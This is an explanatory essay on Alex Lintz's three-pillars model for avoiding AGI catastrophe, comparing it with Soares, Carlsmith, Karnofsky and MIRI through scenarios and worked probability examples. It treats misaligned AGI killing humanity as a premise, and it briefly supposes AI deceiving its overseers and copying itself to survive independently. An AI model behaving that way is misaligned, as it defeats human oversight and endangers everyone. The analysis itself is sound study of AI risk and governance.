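# Alex Lintz's three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe

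## What does the three pillars model say, and where did it come from?

The three pillars model is a short account of what humanity would have to get right to avoid a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alex Lintz, an AI governance researcher, published it in August 2022. Lintz argues that humanity needs enough combined success in technical research on making AGI safe, decisions about whether to deploy an AGI, and coordination between the organisations able to deploy one. Humanity generally needs at least a little success in each, according to Lintz.

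AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Lintz doesn't try to draw an exact boundary, which is vague because people differ and because AI systems far exceed them at some tasks while lagging at others. The worry behind his model was common among safety researchers at the time. In *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a report from the same month, Ngo (2022) argued that AGIs may surpass human capabilities at a wide range of important tasks and, unless people act to prevent it, will likely use their intelligence to pursue goals that humans would find very undesirable. Ngo calls such goals "misaligned".

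Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Lintz uses a much weaker definition, under which an AGI is aligned if it does not kill everyone when somebody deploys it, even if it disappoints its users in many lesser ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay *AGI Ruin* shaped much of this debate, asked for little more than an outcome in which some people survive.

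Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether a company releases a model to the public or only runs it internally. Lintz doesn't distinguish between these cases. He treats deployment as a single act after which people can no longer change their minds.

Lintz came to the subject from economics and policy, which may help explain why two of his three pillars concern organisations and governments. He has a master's in economics from the University of Zurich and a first degree in international affairs, and he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. His profile at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he is an affiliate, describes him as an independent AI governance researcher and a co-founder of the AI Safety Communications Centre. In an application on the charitable funding site Manifund, Lintz called himself "something of an entrepreneur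 in the AI governance space" and listed an archive and a strategy retreat among the projects he had helped start.

Lintz published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 August 2022 and cross-posted it the same day to LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers read. He wanted to help longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future, picture in some detail what success would look like. In the "epistemic status" at the top, a customary note on how much trust a post deserves, he says that a conversation with Nate Soares loosely inspired the model, that it may since have drifted a long way from what Soares had in mind, and that he thinks it is useful for examining possible interventions. On LessWrong he adds that he is sure the model has flaws and just hasn't spent enough time to find them.

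### Soares's list

Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley known for its pessimism about AGI. He published his own version of the model on 27 July 2022, a week before Lintz, under his forum name So8res. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he mentions having discussed the model with Lintz and puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. He argues that many things have to go right at once for humanity to survive, and that there are many separate ways to fail, any one of which could lead to ruin. This is what he means by "disjunctive". He was responding to people who kept asking how he could be so confident of a catastrophe that, to them, seemed to require a run of strange accidents.

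Soares sorts the things that must go right into three groups, one of which concerns the state of the world. There has to be some way to prevent the world's destruction using an early AGI that is no more capable than people can realistically align. At least one leading organisation has to know of such a strategy, accept it, and then have time to build its AGI, align it and carry out the plan. Soares thinks this very likely requires either that only one organisation is able to build AGI for several years, or that all the capable organisations are cautious and friendly and deliberately avoid putting much pressure on each other. Governments also have to avoid flailing in ways that stop whichever group could have prevented the destruction.

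Technical alignment has its own conditions for success. Researchers must be close enough to AGI development for their work to be a central input. They must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and their approach must be productive. Unless they have a great deal of time, the problems must be ones where many people's efforts add up or where few steps depend on earlier ones. Much of the work must also happen without an actual AGI to study, or else the world must hold off deploying a misaligned AGI until the research is done.

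The remaining requirements concern what goes on inside the organisations that get there first:

- The teams have to care about alignment in the right way. Soares's example of the wrong way is the belief that one need only raise the AGI with kindness.
- The internal bureaucracy has to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, quite possibly while its experts disagree and under immense social and time pressure.
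- People inside have to notice dangerous warning signs, and may need a lot of standing with their colleagues for the warning to count.
- The team must not split up in a way that spreads the technology, or leak the technology or the insights behind it. Secrecy matters because a lead buys time. It might mean three years to work out alignment after reaching AGI, as opposed to six months.

Soares calls this a toy model and says the lists are incomplete. He leaves out deliberate misuse because he is fairly optimistic that the people in charge would behave reasonably if humanity met all these requirements. He also accepts that the requirements are correlated, so nobody should simply multiply their probabilities. He remarks in passing that some of them trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor global coordination. Lintz built his model around that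 remark.

### The pillars and their levels

Lintz begins with a background assumption: "Deploying unaligned AGI means doom." If humanity builds and deploys such a system, he writes, it will almost certainly kill us all. He rules out rescue by people stopping the AGI, by the AGI happening to arrive at values that lead it to spare us, or by anything else. Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that a failure on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal. Lintz states the idea as a premise, which Soares had not done; a commenter named titotal had complained about that omission under Soares's post. Later critics have disputed the assumption, but the rest of the model depends on it, because it reduces the whole problem to never deploying unaligned AGI.

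The technical alignment pillar covers progress towards an AGI that won't kill everyone, and the ability to recognise before deployment whether a system is misaligned. The safety-conscious deployment decisions pillar covers how well the organisations capable of deploying AGI understand the risk, and how able they are to act on their own judgement of whether a system is safe, including by leaving it switched off. The coordination pillar covers how the conditions those organisations work under, and their relations with one another, encourage or discourage deploying an unaligned AGI.

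Lintz describes three levels of success for each pillar, though he notes that the real scale is continuous. Strong success on one pillar largely removes the need for success on the others. He adds in a footnote that people still can't neglect the others entirely, but that business as usual on them would probably be enough. Partial success on one pillar must be combined with partial success elsewhere. If one pillar fails, only strong success on at least one other can prevent catastrophe.

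| Pillar | Strong success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Someone solves the problem before anyone can deploy AGI. The solution is accessible to all and has no clear drawbacks. | Very talented people work on the right problem and solve it a few months or years after the first actor could deploy. They can tell whether the solution works. | People work on the wrong problem, or on none. At that pace a solution might arrive decades after the first actor could deploy. |
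| Deployment decisions | Leaders who grasp how large and complex the risks are control every system that matters. They always tell true solutions from false ones and hold back whenever they should. | All actors able to deploy are fairly good at telling true solutions from false ones. They listen to their teams and adopt the latest tools. | At least one actor would deploy an AGI that is in fact unsafe, because it fails to see the danger or doesn't care. |
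| Coordination | Countries agree almost unanimously that deploying unaligned AGI would be disastrous. They control computing power strictly and limit who has enough of it to build AGI. | Decision-makers face no undue pressure to deploy unsafe systems, for instance because labs cooperate or one lab has a strong lead. | Strong pressures push towards unsafe deployment, or someone blocks efforts to do the right thing. |

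The technical levels differ mostly in when a solution arrives. Lintz counts a solution that comes two years after the first lab could have deployed as a partial success, but only because he imagines that somebody might wait two years for it. Otherwise it would come too late to matter.

The rating of the technical pillar also depends on what "the right problem" means. Lintz refers readers to another of Soares's 2022 posts, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, for the meaning. Soares thinks the hard part is to point an AGI's motivations reliably at something its makers choose, and to have this hold even when the system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond anything in its training. He thought that most alignment researchers, weighted by the hours they put in, weren't working on this at all. He expected the few who were to need about a century at the past decade's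 rate of progress. By his account, the technical pillar was at "failure" when Lintz wrote. A reader who thinks the field was already working on the right things would rate it higher, and Lintz's definitions don't settle who is correct.

A single reckless actor is enough to make the deployment pillar fail. Lintz also counts actors whom others merely believe to have a decent chance of getting an unsafe AGI, because a lab that thinks a careless rival is close behind may cut corners to get there first, even if the rival is nowhere near. This pillar overlaps somewhat with the technical one, since both include telling true solutions from false ones. Lintz treats whether a solution works as a technical question, and whom to believe about it as a problem for an organisation's leaders, unless they do the technical thinking themselves.

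"Coordination" is a slightly misleading name for the last pillar. A strong lead by one lab counts as partial success even if that lab has never spoken to its competitors, so the pillar is really about competitive pressure, and agreements are one way to reduce it.

### What Lintz changed

Soares's groups match Lintz's pillars fairly well. Both include technical alignment under that name. Soares's internal dynamics of organisations corresponds to Lintz's deployment decisions, and much of his state of the world corresponds to coordination, including the choice between a single leader and a set of friendly rivals. Soares also worries about people who would raise an AGI with kindness. In one of Lintz's illustrative scenarios, a newly elected American president has the same theory, and Lintz notes that real and powerful people hold this view. The two schemes differ most on splits and leaks. Soares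 treats these as failures inside a team, but their main effect is to increase the number of organisations in the race, which makes coordination harder in Lintz's scheme.

Lintz's most visible change was to turn a list of requirements into a set of scales. Soares mostly writes about what "needs" to happen and treats trade-offs as a qualification. Lintz makes the trade-offs central and lets people do well, badly or middlingly on each pillar, which he illustrates with a points system. This also changes the model's purpose. Soares was defending a conclusion and gave a probability for it. Lintz gives no probability of his own and allows that any of the pillars might turn out to be trivial or impossible, so someone far more hopeful than Soares could use the same three headings to explain their hope.

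Lintz also left out Soares's requirement of a known strategy for using AGI to prevent the world's destruction, and I think this omission matters more than the softening. Lintz's happy scenarios end when somebody deploys an aligned AGI.

Yet he also assumes that one aligned AGI does nothing to make the next one safe. If a second lab can still deploy an unaligned system a month later, everyone dies anyway, unless the first AGI somehow prevents it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares similarly argues that labs in an alliance still have to use their cooperation to end the period of acute risk before someone outside the alliance ends the world.

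In a footnote, Lintz mentions that one actor might deploy a safe AGI in a way that stops others from deploying unsafe ones, but he offers this only as a way to keep the number of dangerous actors small. His questions for future work include whether deploying an aligned AGI can count as total success.

The same list includes building a formal version of the model and making the pillars more distinct from one another. The second would address what Lintz considers the model's main flaw, that the pillars are deeply interconnected. For example, technical progress helps leaders judge whether a proposed solution is real, and labs whose leaders worry about AGI are more likely to coordinate. He also wrote that he had "some intuition" that the model might break down under further scrutiny.

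## Are all three pillars necessary, or can one stand in for another?

Lintz's post gives three inconsistent conditions for success. In the summary, he writes that "we need to simultaneously succeed at three difficult problems". In the main text, he offers a points scale as an aid to intuition. Victory takes 100 "pillar points", which can come almost evenly from the three pillars (33, 33 and 34) or mostly from one (90, 5 and 5). He also says that people generally need at least minimal progress on every pillar, which amounts to requiring 100 points with a minimum on each.

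A split of 95-5-0, with nothing for coordination, shows how the conditions differ:

| Technical, deployment, coordination | Succeed at all three | 100 points in total | 100 points and a minimum on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33-33-34 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 90-5-5 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 95-5-0 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The version with a minimum is probably Lintz's considered view. It's the only one he gives a reason for, namely that even a cheap and easy alignment solution does nothing until the leading developers adopt it. It also fits his lopsided example, which gives each of the weaker pillars five points rather than zero. The line in the summary makes more sense as a description of the likely situation, in which nobody achieves strong success on any pillar and all three have to contribute. Still, "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Lintz never says how many points the minimum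 is. His open questions include whether some pillars matter more than others and whether "50% success" means anything.

The minimum needed from the weaker pillars must be quite low, since in one of Lintz's scenarios they contribute only enough for labs to notice a working solution and use it. Researchers at MIRI stumble on a complete solution to alignment and send it to every lab in the world. Competition is intense and leadership is poor, but the leaders can see that the solution works, and Baidu deploys an aligned AGI.

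Success on one pillar can also make success on another easier. Lintz imagines a foolproof way to read an AGI's mind, which would be the ideal result of interpretability research, the attempt to read what a model is computing from its internal activity. He gives this 60 technical points. Anyone with the method could see whether an AGI was aligned, so spreading knowledge of it would earn another 60 points on deployment decisions without much extra effort, already bringing the total to 120.

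Mind-reading alone doesn't seem to be enough. It would expose a misaligned AGI, but it wouldn't tell anyone how to build an aligned one. A leader who saw that an AGI was misaligned and didn't care would still fail the deployment pillar, by Lintz's definition.

### What happens in the scenarios

Lintz tells eight short stories, and in five of them everyone dies. He made them up to illustrate what he means, so they aren't evidence of how the world works.

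In four of the five disasters, partial success on two pillars can't make up for failure on the third. In one story, where Lintz blames coordination, DeepMind has a large alignment team and is almost ready to deploy an aligned AGI when it receives false intelligence that Microsoft is about to deploy its own. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, deploys too early because he thinks his company's system is more likely to go well than Microsoft's. In another, where Lintz blames the technical pillar, the US government dominates AI, shuts down competing projects and has people working round the clock on safety, but they have no reliable alignment technique and no tool for detecting misalignment. After a decade of delays and mounting public pressure, the head of the lab declares himself pretty sure that the AGI is safe.

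Two more stories begin the same way, with a few labs that are clearly ahead, cooperate somewhat and want to align AGI before deploying it. In the happy version, OpenAI finds a solution one year after the labs could first have deployed AGI, and third parties can easily verify it. In the unhappy version, two years pass with no solution in sight, and China, fearing a world dominated by the United States, copies a leading lab's model and risks deploying it. Both versions have partial success on all three pillars, and Lintz doesn't score either, so a reader could only tell which one reached 100 points from the ending.

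In the strangest success scenario, the United States and China reach a stalemate. Both governments take the risk fully seriously and choose competent leaders, but they reach no real agreement, and barely anyone works on the right technical problem. Neither country releases its AGI because each knows that doing so could destroy the world. After 50 years, scientists learn to emulate human minds, the emulated minds solve alignment, and the United States deploys an aligned AGI.

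Lintz presents this as strong success on deployment decisions alone. But half a century of mutual deterrence surely belongs under the coordination pillar, so the story is a better example of two pillars supporting each other.

In each of Lintz's three happy endings, somebody deploys an aligned AGI. None of these endings rests on coordination alone, and Lintz offers no story of strong coordination success, as he does for the other two pillars. Yet a permanent worldwide ban would meet his stated aim of never deploying an unaligned AGI. Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) calls this kind of outcome "costly non-failure", in which people keep control but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Carlsmith would accept it if necessary. But in a 2026 essay on restraint, he argues that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that efforts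 at restraint will in practice be too imperfect to stop it from ever being built anyway.

### Lag and delay

The scenarios suggest a simpler condition than the points. What follows is a reconstruction, which Lintz doesn't state. Call the time between the first ability to deploy AGI and the arrival of a working alignment solution the *lag*. Call the time for which every capable actor refrains from deploying an unsafe AGI the *delay*. Success then has two requirements:

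- The lag must not exceed the delay.
- The actors must recognise the true solution and adopt it.

Lintz's own figures fit:

| Scenario | Lag | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI finds a total solution | None | None needed | Aligned AGI |
| OpenAI finds a solution in time | One year | At least one year | Aligned AGI |
| China copies a leading model | More than two years | Two years or a little more | Everyone dies |
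| Decade of holdups | More than ten years | About ten years | Everyone dies |
| US-China stalemate | 50 years or a little more | At least as long | Aligned AGI |

The DeepMind story has no dates, but it fits as well. The lag was nearly over, and a false report cut the delay short.

The pillars can substitute for one another because technical work shortens the lag, while good deployment decisions and coordination lengthen the delay. A large gain on either side can make up for weakness on the other. A minimum is still required because a solution only helps if people recognize and adopt it.

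The reconstruction also shows that the points mislead by counting every bit of progress towards the total. A delay of 49 years when the lag is 50 ends as badly as no delay at all. The decade of holdups involved far more restraint than the year in which OpenAI succeeded, but it did not change the outcome.

### One actor can end the delay

Lintz's deployment pillar fails if even one actor would deploy an unsafe AGI, so the delay lasts only as long as the least patient actor is willing to wait. As an illustration that isn't in his post, if each actor independently refrains with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them refrain is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for five actors and about 0.36 for twenty.

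If each of five actors has a 0.95 chance of refraining in a single year, the chance that all five last ten years is only about 8 per cent. For the stalemate to have even odds of lasting 50 years, each of the two governments would have to keep its yearly chance of deploying below about 0.7 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises towards 1 as N grows. In the paper's example, each actor errs about 16 per cent of the time, so with four actors the chance of at least one mistake is about half. Everyone in the model wants what is best for all, so a group of well-meaning labs could fail Lintz's deployment pillar through honest error.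 Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should demand stronger evidence before acting when there are more actors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI and cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes may never be able to deploy an AGI, but one harmful deployment would be enough for the pillar to fail.

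Real actors influence each other's decisions, which can help or hurt. DeepMind deploys because it believes Microsoft will. But Carlsmith shows how restraint by one side can make restraint rational for the other. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if only your country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that.

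In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better to race whatever the other did. Carlsmith's case is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. That makes Lintz's stalemate more plausible, since the two governments need no treaty if both fear catastrophe enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise describes a situation in which two states both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, though each worries that the other will exploit its restraint. It also describes a situation in which racing is the only stable outcome. All of this depends on what leaders believe, because a government that thinks its AGI is safe will rush regardless.

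The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the effect of one lab's caution with that of a common rule. In his model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, taking 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that limits every lab's research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. When only one lab follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

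Gan also models a technical route, in which every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent but keeps racing. The chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent. These figures are from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts. Slowing down helps in the model because safety researchers keep learning during the extra months. Without that learning, a slower pace can mean longer exposure to danger. Coordination in Gan's model therefore makes technical work more valuable but can't replace it, which is a good reason for Lintz to have no success story built on coordination alone.

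### Why the chances don't multiply

In a footnote, Lintz warns against multiplying the pillars' separate chances of success, as a pessimist might do by giving each one 10 per cent and getting 0.1 per cent overall. Success on one pillar is correlated with success on the others, because a world with more competence and a better-calibrated awareness of the risk would do better on all three.

Soares thought his own requirements were correlated mainly because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest. He wrote that however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He didn't think that chance was high, and cited the American government's response to COVID-19 as evidence. By his account, federal authorities banned private testing and confiscated protective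 equipment that states had bought.

An example, again not from either post, shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is competent. Each pillar succeeds with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.022 if it isn't, so each has about a 10 per cent chance overall. The chance that all three succeed is about 0.1 × 0.8³, or 5 per cent, roughly fifty times the 0.1 per cent that multiplying their overall chances gives. Nearly all of that 5 per cent comes from the competent world. Adding a fourth pillar of the same kind would lower the chance that all succeed only to about 4 per cent.

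Correlation raises the chance of survival in this calculation only because every pillar must succeed. If strong success on any one pillar were enough, three independent 10 per cent chances would give a 27 per cent chance of survival, while the correlated version would give about 16 per cent, because the pillars tend to fail together. So the more someone relies on one pillar standing in for another, the more correlation should worry them. Lintz's mixed condition lies somewhere in between, and without knowing the size of the minimum, nobody can say whether correlation raises or lowers the chance of survival.

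### Other ways to divide the problem

Mind-reading can count toward both the technical and the deployment pillar because both include judging solutions. This overlap also makes it hard to assign a failure to one pillar. Lintz classes the decade of holdups as a technical failure because the team had no tool for detecting misalignment, but one could equally blame a leader who gave in to public pressure and deployed without one.

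A commenter on the post suggested a two-part division from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which people can work to reduce the alignment tax or find ways to pay it. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry defines the tax as the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum, where aligning a system makes it useless. Reducing the tax corresponds to Lintz's technical pillar. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, paying it can mean persuading individual actors or helping groups to coordinate, so it covers both of his other pillars.

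Developers of current models already face a mild form of this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews findings that safety training can impair a model's reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to implement and reduce capability little. Its method adds synthetic data to existing training material and seems to affect general capabilities only marginally. Neither paper shows what the tax on an AGI would be, but methods with a lower tax are easier to adopt, as Lintz's model predicts.

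The alignment tax describes the trade between lag and delay well, with the lag as the extra time alignment needs and the delay as how much of that time the actors will wait. It works less well when nobody knows how to build an aligned AGI at all, which is Lintz's idea of technical failure. It also leaves out recognition, since a lab can put great effort into a solution that turns out to be false.

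Carlsmith treats recognition as a separate factor. His three "security factors" are safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is), and capability restraint (the ability to hold back or steer development when safety requires it). In his model, each developer has a "safety range", the most powerful systems it can develop or deploy safely. Safety progress extends this range, risk evaluation lets the developer tell where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer within it.

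This removes much of the double counting, although Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that making systems safe and knowing when they are safe remain closely tied. The drawback is that a lab's own caution and an agreement between rivals now both count as restraint. Gan's results suggest that this difference matters a great deal, and Carlsmith restores it in his 2026 essay by separating individual from collective restraint. A lab with a lead can slow down by itself, but only while its lead lasts.

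The essay also gives some idea of how long a collective delay could last. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could control computing power well enough to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, because algorithms keep improving and governments can't easily monitor research on them. At recent rates of improvement, an outlaw project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might well slow during a pause. But at these rates, a coalition could plausibly cover the one-year lag in Lintz's OpenAI story and would struggle to cover the decade of holdups, let alone 50 years. Carlsmith therefore supports serious work on restraint but rejects the view that the safety community should give up on technical alignment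 and pursue restraint alone.

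## Where does the model tell people to put their effort?

Lintz doesn't rank the pillars. He thinks where to put effort depends on how hard each pillar is, and people disagree about that. He suggests describing their disagreements with two parameters: return on effort, meaning how much progress a given amount of work produces on a pillar, and how likely the pillar is to reach a sufficient level.

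He sketches three views in these terms:

- Many technical safety researchers think technical work has by far the best return. They consider coordination and deployment decisions too hard to influence to be worth trying.
- MIRI, as Lintz understands it, doesn't think the pillars are especially difficult in themselves, but expects humanity as it is to struggle with every one of them. A more capable civilisation could succeed, whereas ours is heading neither for total success on one pillar nor for enough partial success on all three. Lintz says this framing really helped him understand MIRI's pessimism.
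- Some governance researchers trust institutions to recognise the danger over time. They can imagine this bringing success on the technical and deployment pillars while competitive pressure still ruins everything, so they work on coordination.

The technical researchers' view is incomplete as Lintz states it, because it covers only return on effort. If coordination is hopeless and also falls below the minimum, technical work can't prevent catastrophe. These researchers also need to believe that the other pillars will reach the minimum without their help.

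For a wider range of views, Lintz refers readers to a table that the governance researcher Matthijs Maas had published a month earlier. *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (Maas, 2022) distinguishes 15 perspectives, including a placeholder for any Maas hasn't thought of, and sorts them by how optimistic they are about the technical side and about governance. "Pivotal engineering" treats the first AGI as a technical problem that its makers must solve on the first try, after which they use it to deal with any unsafe systems. "Partisan" means helping one chosen developer win the race safely, "coalitional" means building a joint AGI programme to avoid a race, and "containing" means coordinating to delay AGI or never build it.

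One reader worried that the table seemed to derive a strategy from a person's level of optimism. The reader pointed out that knowing someone's strategy tells you a lot about their optimism, but several strategies are reasonable for any given level. Maas agreed to add a disclaimer. His own weakly held preference was to spread effort over six perspectives. If timelines were extremely short and alignment had reasonably good chances, he would switch to pivotal engineering and to regulation written explicitly for future AI. If alignment had almost no chance, he would switch to containing. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024) likewise includes a global moratorium among its options, mainly to buy time for alignment, governance and defensive measures.

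### What the minimum costs

Lintz writes that a necessary pillar may be worth working on even if it is not very tractable. If every pillar seems likely to reach its minimum anyway, it makes more sense to work wherever progress is easiest.

Suppose, in an example that isn't from his post, that the world has 60 pillar points on technical alignment, 20 on deployment decisions and 2 on coordination, which leaves it 18 short of 100. Each pillar needs at least 5 points. Another point takes one unit of effort on the technical pillar, two on deployment and four on coordination.

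| Points bought | Final position | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 technical | 78-20-2 | 18 | Fails: coordination is below 5 |
| 15 technical, 3 coordination | 75-20-5 | 27 | Succeeds |
| 10 technical, 8 coordination | 70-20-10 | 42 | Succeeds, even if the minimum is 10 |

The three coordination points make the difference between success and failure, even though they take more effort than any others. Somebody who looked only at return on effort would put everything into technical work and fail with exactly 100 points. Once coordination reaches 5, every remaining unit of effort should go to technical work.

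The last row shows why Lintz calls prioritisation hard. Nobody knows the minimum, and a planner who assumed it was 5 would stop at 27 units and fail if it was really 10.

The order of work can also matter, since Lintz expects success on one pillar to make work on the others more productive. If the first ten technical points halved the resources needed for coordination, say by producing clear evidence of danger, the successful plan in the second row would take 21 units instead of 27. The example also assumes a single planner who controls all the resources. A person choosing a career has to guess what everyone else will do, and if others are already supplying the three coordination points, that person should do technical work.

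### Redundant efforts and shared benefits

Lintz wants people to use the model to build fuller theories of victory. In his example, the longtermist community simultaneously persuades the US government to take AGI risk seriously, places someone in the room where leading labs make deployment decisions, and scouts the world for talented safety researchers. Ideally, he adds, several redundant efforts would try to solve each pillar partly or fully.

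The case for redundancy is that any single effort can fail for reasons its planners didn't foresee. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) makes this argument about Google's safety plan of April 2025, which it says needs eight conditions to hold. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding, the plan would have about a 43 per cent chance of working. The essay recommends combining measures that rest on different assumptions, so that one still works if the assumptions behind the others are false.

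But redundant efforts can interfere with each other. Maas points out that some strategies involve talking openly to policymakers about AGI, while others involve avoiding the subject. Backing one developer may also make it harder to build a coalition of all developers.

Work that helps on several pillars at once avoids some of this. Lintz's example is building agreement among machine-learning researchers that AI safety matters, which would probably win over some important decision-makers. It could also help create an international community of experts with a shared understanding of the risk, which would make coordination between countries easier.

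Cybersecurity may be an even better example. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine visions of how the world might get through the transition to powerful AI, and find better security at AI developers desirable in almost all of them. In Lintz's terms, better security limits how many actors could deploy a stolen model. Increasing the American lead over China is more divisive, and looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

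### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disagreed in 2023 with the idea that survival requires several unlikely successes. He distinguishes a plan from a playbook. Starting a company takes a plan, because several things have to happen that wouldn't happen by default. Karnofsky doesn't think avoiding an AI takeover is like this. He sees a real chance of survival even if the groups working on the problem barely grow and make no surprising discoveries.

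He therefore offers a set of measures, each of which helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well, even when people badly neglect the others:

- **Alignment research.** The first roughly human-level systems may turn out to be fairly easy to align, in which case modest progress could be decisive. One convincing demonstration of an AI deceiving its overseers could also strengthen the case for regulation.
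- **Standards and monitoring.** Companies might voluntarily agree not to deploy an AI that could copy itself and survive on its own unless they could show that it was secure and aligned. Even a standard that companies could game would give them more reason to invest in safety, and governments might later adopt and enforce it.
- **A successful, careful AI lab.** Such a lab could pay for alignment work and set practices that others copy. With a lead of several months, it could use its AI systems for huge amounts of safety research.
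- **Information security.** Imperfect protection might still mean that stealing a dangerous model takes months.

Karnofsky considers the careful lab the riskiest of the four, because AI labs can do almost unlimited harm and outsiders can't reliably tell whether to trust their leaders. He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.

Much of the disagreement with Lintz disappears if the height of the bar is unknown. Suppose the bar is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 points, instead of exactly at 100. Each additional point in that range then raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, so separate measures each help, as Karnofsky says.

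Lintz and Karnofsky still disagree about the minimum each pillar needs. Lintz thinks complete neglect of one pillar will generally ruin the work on the others. Karnofsky thinks each measure can help even if others are neglected, which in Lintz's terms means that neglected pillars will often reach their minimum by default. Neither offers evidence about where the minimum lies. Karnofsky's view leaves people much freer to choose what to work on. He thinks most people can reasonably choose among his measures by personal fit, whereas someone following Lintz's model might end up working on a pillar that suits them badly because nobody else is working on it.

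### How priorities moved

In 2022 Lintz guessed at how the time available would affect the pillars. With 10 years left rather than 50, people would have less time to solve alignment, persuade labs and governments, and build institutions for coordination. But fewer actors would probably matter, and they might be easier to influence.

By January 2025, Lintz thought AGI was likely to arrive far sooner than most people had expected. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, he argued that this and several other developments had made many existing AI governance strategies obsolete, and probably some technical ones. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently said they expected AGI within three years. Lintz concluded that people should give much less weight to plans that take several years to produce results. He thought even a 30 per cent chance of AGI in under four years could be enough to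 make preparing for that scenario a top priority, because doing so often does little harm if AGI comes later.

Donald Trump's return to the presidency upset other plans. It seemed to Lintz that many governance researchers had implicitly counted on another Democratic administration, and he thought small adjustments to their proposals wouldn't be enough.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had reproduced OpenAI's new reasoning model at much lower cost and published most of its methods. Lintz had last heard that the United States was about two years ahead of China. He now put the lead at roughly 3 to 12 months, and advised people to assume that China could steal American models anyway. He had hoped that short timelines would mean fewer actors, but this also seemed less likely now, since an openly released AGI would make third countries far more relevant.

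The pillars help explain the essay's conclusion, though it never mentions them. In 2022 Lintz had given two examples of partial success on coordination: a strong lead by one lab and cooperation between labs. DeepSeek made it much harder to count on a lead, so coordination depended more on cooperation. In line with his rule about necessary but difficult pillars, Lintz argued that an international agreement was far more important than people had thought, though he wasn't sure whether it had become more or less likely.

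Lintz's practical advice, which he called far more speculative, changed accordingly. He now expected less from working with the European Union and Britain, appealing to the American left, and pursuing international agreements not designed with Trump in mind. He recommended communicating with the general public or right-leaning elites, building contacts with the new administration, and taking jobs in leading labs. He expected labs to keep their best models to themselves for longer, which would make it hard for outsiders to contribute to alignment.

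A commenter on the essay disagreed with Lintz about jobs in labs, writing that openly available models had moved closer to the frontier over the past year and that researchers inside labs mostly seemed worse placed to do research than those outside. Lintz replied that insiders would be valuable mainly around the arrival of AGI, when he expected labs to lock everything down. If both are right, a researcher has to choose between doing better work outside a lab now and having access inside one when AGI arrives.

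MIRI changed course even more sharply. In 2023 it began to shift its focus from technical research to policy and communications. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of its technical governance team compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
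| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then agree to halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races for global dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

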